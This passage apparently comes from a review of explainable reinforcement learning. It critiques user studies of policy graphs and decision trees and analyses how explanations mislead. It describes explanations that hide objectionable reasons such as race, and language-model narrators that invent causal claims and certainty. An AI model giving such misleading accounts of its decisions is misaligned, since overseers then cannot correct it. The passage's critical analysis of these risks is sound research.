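The analysis covers explanations that score or select inputs for a single decision. All eight criteria rely on the model's outputs, so none of them would separate networks A and B, which give the same output for every input. The argument still applies to SIA's influence scores, since "the buffer has a high score" is just as open to interpretation. An operator with a faulty throughput sensor wants to know whether the action would change without that reading, which is what comprehensiveness measures. Someone designing a simple backup controller that reads only throughput needs to know whether throughput is enough, which is what sufficiency measures.

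## What people conclude from symbolic explanations

An operator can draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate graph or rule. Some user studies check for this by asking people to predict what the agent will do, since a prediction can be marked right or wrong. Others ask people to rate how well they understand the agent or how much they trust it. A high rating is weak evidence of understanding, because people can also give high ratings after a misleading explanation.

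### Predicting the agent's next action

Liu and colleagues tested their policy graphs, called CAPS, on 163 paid online workers. Each worker saw one frame from the task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. Some also saw a CAPS graph, while others saw a graph made with Topin and Veloso's method, one made with a clustering method by Zahavy and colleagues, or no graph. The workers picked the node that matched the frame, learned the right answer, and then predicted the agent's next action.

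| Graph shown | Workers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80 percent for CAPS and 10 percent for the next best method, but the figures in these detailed results are 70 and 16 percent. The gap is still large. However, only the CAPS graph described its nodes in words, such as "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly". Matching a picture to an unlabelled node is much harder, so the study mostly shows that verbal labels help. Adding similar labels to the other two graphs would show whether CAPS also groups the states better.

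Workers without a graph were right 3 percent of the time, whereas guessing among the car's three actions would be right about a third of the time. Their intuition must have been systematically wrong in the three frames that the researchers picked. Liu and colleagues chose this task because the agent's actions can seem counter-intuitive, and a graph would probably help less with an agent that behaves as people expect.

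In a second study, 50 students read a graph, answered questions about it and then asked up to three "what if" questions. In the simpler of two tasks, more than 90 percent of answers about the agent's next action and its probability of failure were correct. The graph displayed the correct answers, and the study had no comparison group. According to the abstract, at least 68.2 percent of users became more confident, but in the results for the simpler task, about 20.4 percent did and 51.0 percent were unchanged. The higher figure may exclude people who started at the top of the confidence scale.

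*ATA* reports that its graphs made users' predictions 35.7 percent more accurate on average. If this is a relative gain, accuracy could have risen from 40 to 54 percent or from 70 to 95 percent. ATA also retrains the agent, which makes it easier to summarize, so users may have predicted better because the agent was simpler.

### Following a tree

Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to read a decision tree extracted from a Ms. Pac-Man network. The participants worked out the tree's action in four game states and rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action, even if the network would have acted differently. The study therefore measured whether people can follow a tree. The paper claims substantially improved understanding, but the study had no comparison group to support that claim.

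Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 participants to evaluate their newer method. One question gives values of 6,187.5 for feature 2, 765.0 for feature 4 and 6,892.5 for feature 12. These are below the respective thresholds in Qian and Zhao's older tree (6,694.6, 2,304.7 and 14,173.3), so the answer is action 7, and participants can find it without knowing what the features mean. The new tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give no value for feature 13. The participants therefore seem to have read the older tree. If so, their answers and trust ratings are not evidence about the new method.

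### Experts who trusted the graph

Zhang and colleagues measured both prediction and trust in a study of eight experienced players, who got all eight answers right with a causal graph but four of eight without one. If the 16 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the graph's favour about 4 percent of the time. One sample question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. Players with the graph could answer this by doing little more than finding the right arrow.

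The same experts rated the graphs for single decisions 4.75 out of 5 for consistency with the agent's strategies. They had no independent account of those strategies, so the rating shows that the graphs seemed plausible. One expert first thought that a pair of arrows showing Heavy and Ranged units each reducing the other was a contradiction. After the experimenter clarified the arrows, the expert accepted them as a clear and valid trade-off. But this trade-off did not meet the stricter statistical threshold, so the expert was convinced of one of the graph's least certain claims.

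There is even less evidence that people can read SymbXRL's and SIA's explanations, because neither paper's evaluation shows whether a network operator would interpret the graphs correctly. A direct test would show operators recorded sessions and ask them to predict the agent's next action. One group would get SIA's graphs, another the raw measurements, and a third only how often the agent takes each action overall. Some sessions should include misleading labels, such as "Dropping" for a forecast that rises slowly. If the group with the graphs did well on ordinary sessions but worse than the other groups on the mislabeled ones, they would be relying on the labels too much.

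### Explanations that leave out the objectionable reason

An explanation can match most of a system's decisions and still omit the reason that people would object to. *"How Do I Fool You?"* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed this with a system that used race and gender in recommending whether to grant defendants bail. Participants trusted the system more when the explanation replaced these features with correlated ones.

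Suppose a network scheduler gives less capacity to prepaid customers and ignores signal strength. If prepaid customers have a weak signal and other customers a strong one in 90 percent of decisions, the rule "weak signal, less capacity" correctly predicts 90 percent of the scheduler's decisions. An operator would probably accept this rule as sensible engineering.

The deception can be unintentional. SIA's explanations can only include variables that have a graph, so if nobody labels the contract type, it can never appear as a reason. Listing the network's inputs that have no graph would at least warn the reader. Changing the contract type and rerunning the scheduler would reveal the real reason.

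### "Because", "causal chain" and "prioritizes"

Wording can mislead even if nothing is missing. The phrases in the table suggest more than counts can support.

| Phrase | What a reader may conclude | What the log supports |
|---|---|---|
| "It lowered the bitrate because throughput was dropping" | With a steady forecast, the bitrate would have stayed the same | The agent often lowered the bitrate under this label |
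| "A causal chain" | Each event produced the next | The events happened in this order |
| "The agent prioritizes smooth playback" | The network represents this goal and acts on it | The agent's choices were consistent with this goal |

Jabbari and colleagues use the second and third phrases for the antenna scheduler and the streaming agent. Zhang and colleagues describe a "causal chain" that suggests a strategy "from the agent's perspective", although they say elsewhere that their graphs are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning. A user who sees only the graph and its caption would not see that caveat.

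Even the word "when" can mislead because, as Terra and colleagues point out, people may expect the same action every time a condition holds. Their sample explanation for tilting an antenna up gives a percentage for each condition. The first is 19.31 percent, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. It could mean that 19.31 percent of upward tilts happen under this condition, or that the agent tilts up in 19.31 percent of the states that meet it, in which case it usually does something else in those states.

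A streaming explanation in the usual style might be: "The agent chose 750 kilobits per second because throughput is high but dropping." With invented figures, a more careful version would be:

> Throughput is high, and the forecast falls by 1.7 megabits per second per step. Under this label, the agent chose 750 kilobits per second in 70 percent of logged decisions (168 of 240), compared with 30 percent of all decisions. In sessions held back for testing, the graphs covered 92 percent of decisions and predicted the agent's choice in 78 percent of those. Always guessing the most common bitrate would have been right 45 percent of the time. Nobody has tested whether a different forecast would change this choice.

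The count shows how much evidence there is, and the overall share of 30 percent shows the label is informative. Together, agreement and coverage mean the graphs correctly predicted about 72 percent of all test decisions. If an engineer reruns the network with a flat forecast and the bitrate changes, the last sentence can report that result, and it becomes reasonable to use "because" for this decision. The longer version takes more time to read, so a dashboard could show the first two sentences and keep the rest one click away.

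### Language models as narrators

Language models can make graphs and rules easier to use. In Terra and colleagues' system, for example, a language model turns an operator's question into a database query. Language models are less reliable for writing text, and when Terra and colleagues tried DeepSeek and Mixtral models for this, the models lost or misdescribed some of the information.

A language model that narrates an explanation can also add claims that the data don't contain. Qian and colleagues had one explain a decision in Ms. Pac-Man from the extracted tree. The decision fell into a leaf with 76,141 logged states, and the network had chosen action 7 in 75,899 of them, or 99.7 percent. According to the narration, the agent chose action 7 "because" three features were above or below their thresholds, and it recognizes the state as a "high-certainty scenario". But the thresholds belong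 to the tree, and the 99.7 percent measures how consistently the network chose action 7 in that leaf, not how certain it was. If a network gave action 7 a probability of 51 percent in each of these states and always took its most probable action, it would choose action 7 in 100 percent of them.

The prompt encouraged these errors because it included requests for "confidence metrics" and for a reason specific to the game, although the features have no known meaning in the game. A better prompt would limit the narrator to the tree's conditions and counts, and software could check every number in the text against the data. Fluent text still needs such checks. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a language-model pipeline without checks on the policy produced text that was far more fluent than raw tool output but led to slightly fewer correct predictions.

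The clearest evidence on how people respond to conversational explanations comes from a study of loan decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, reports an experiment on explainable AI (XAI) with 306 participants. They judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in 70 percent of cases. One group got no explanation. The others could consult SHAP and four other explanation methods through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots, or a chatbot based on GPT-4. The experiment measured how often people kept a correct first answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

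| Explanation | Final accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot, adapted to the user's criteria | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% |

Every form of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer, and the most flexible chatbot had the largest effect. Its users were also worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying the features that most influenced the AI, as ranked by SHAP. They spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people given no explanations. The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant.

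The researchers added the GPT-4 group after planning the main experiment. Network operators also know their systems better than online participants know loan applications, and newer language models may explain more accurately. Participants who always followed the AI would have scored 70 percent, more than any group achieved, so agreeing with it more often was not in itself a mistake. But the explanations did not help people recognize when the AI was wrong, which an operator who can override an agent needs to do.
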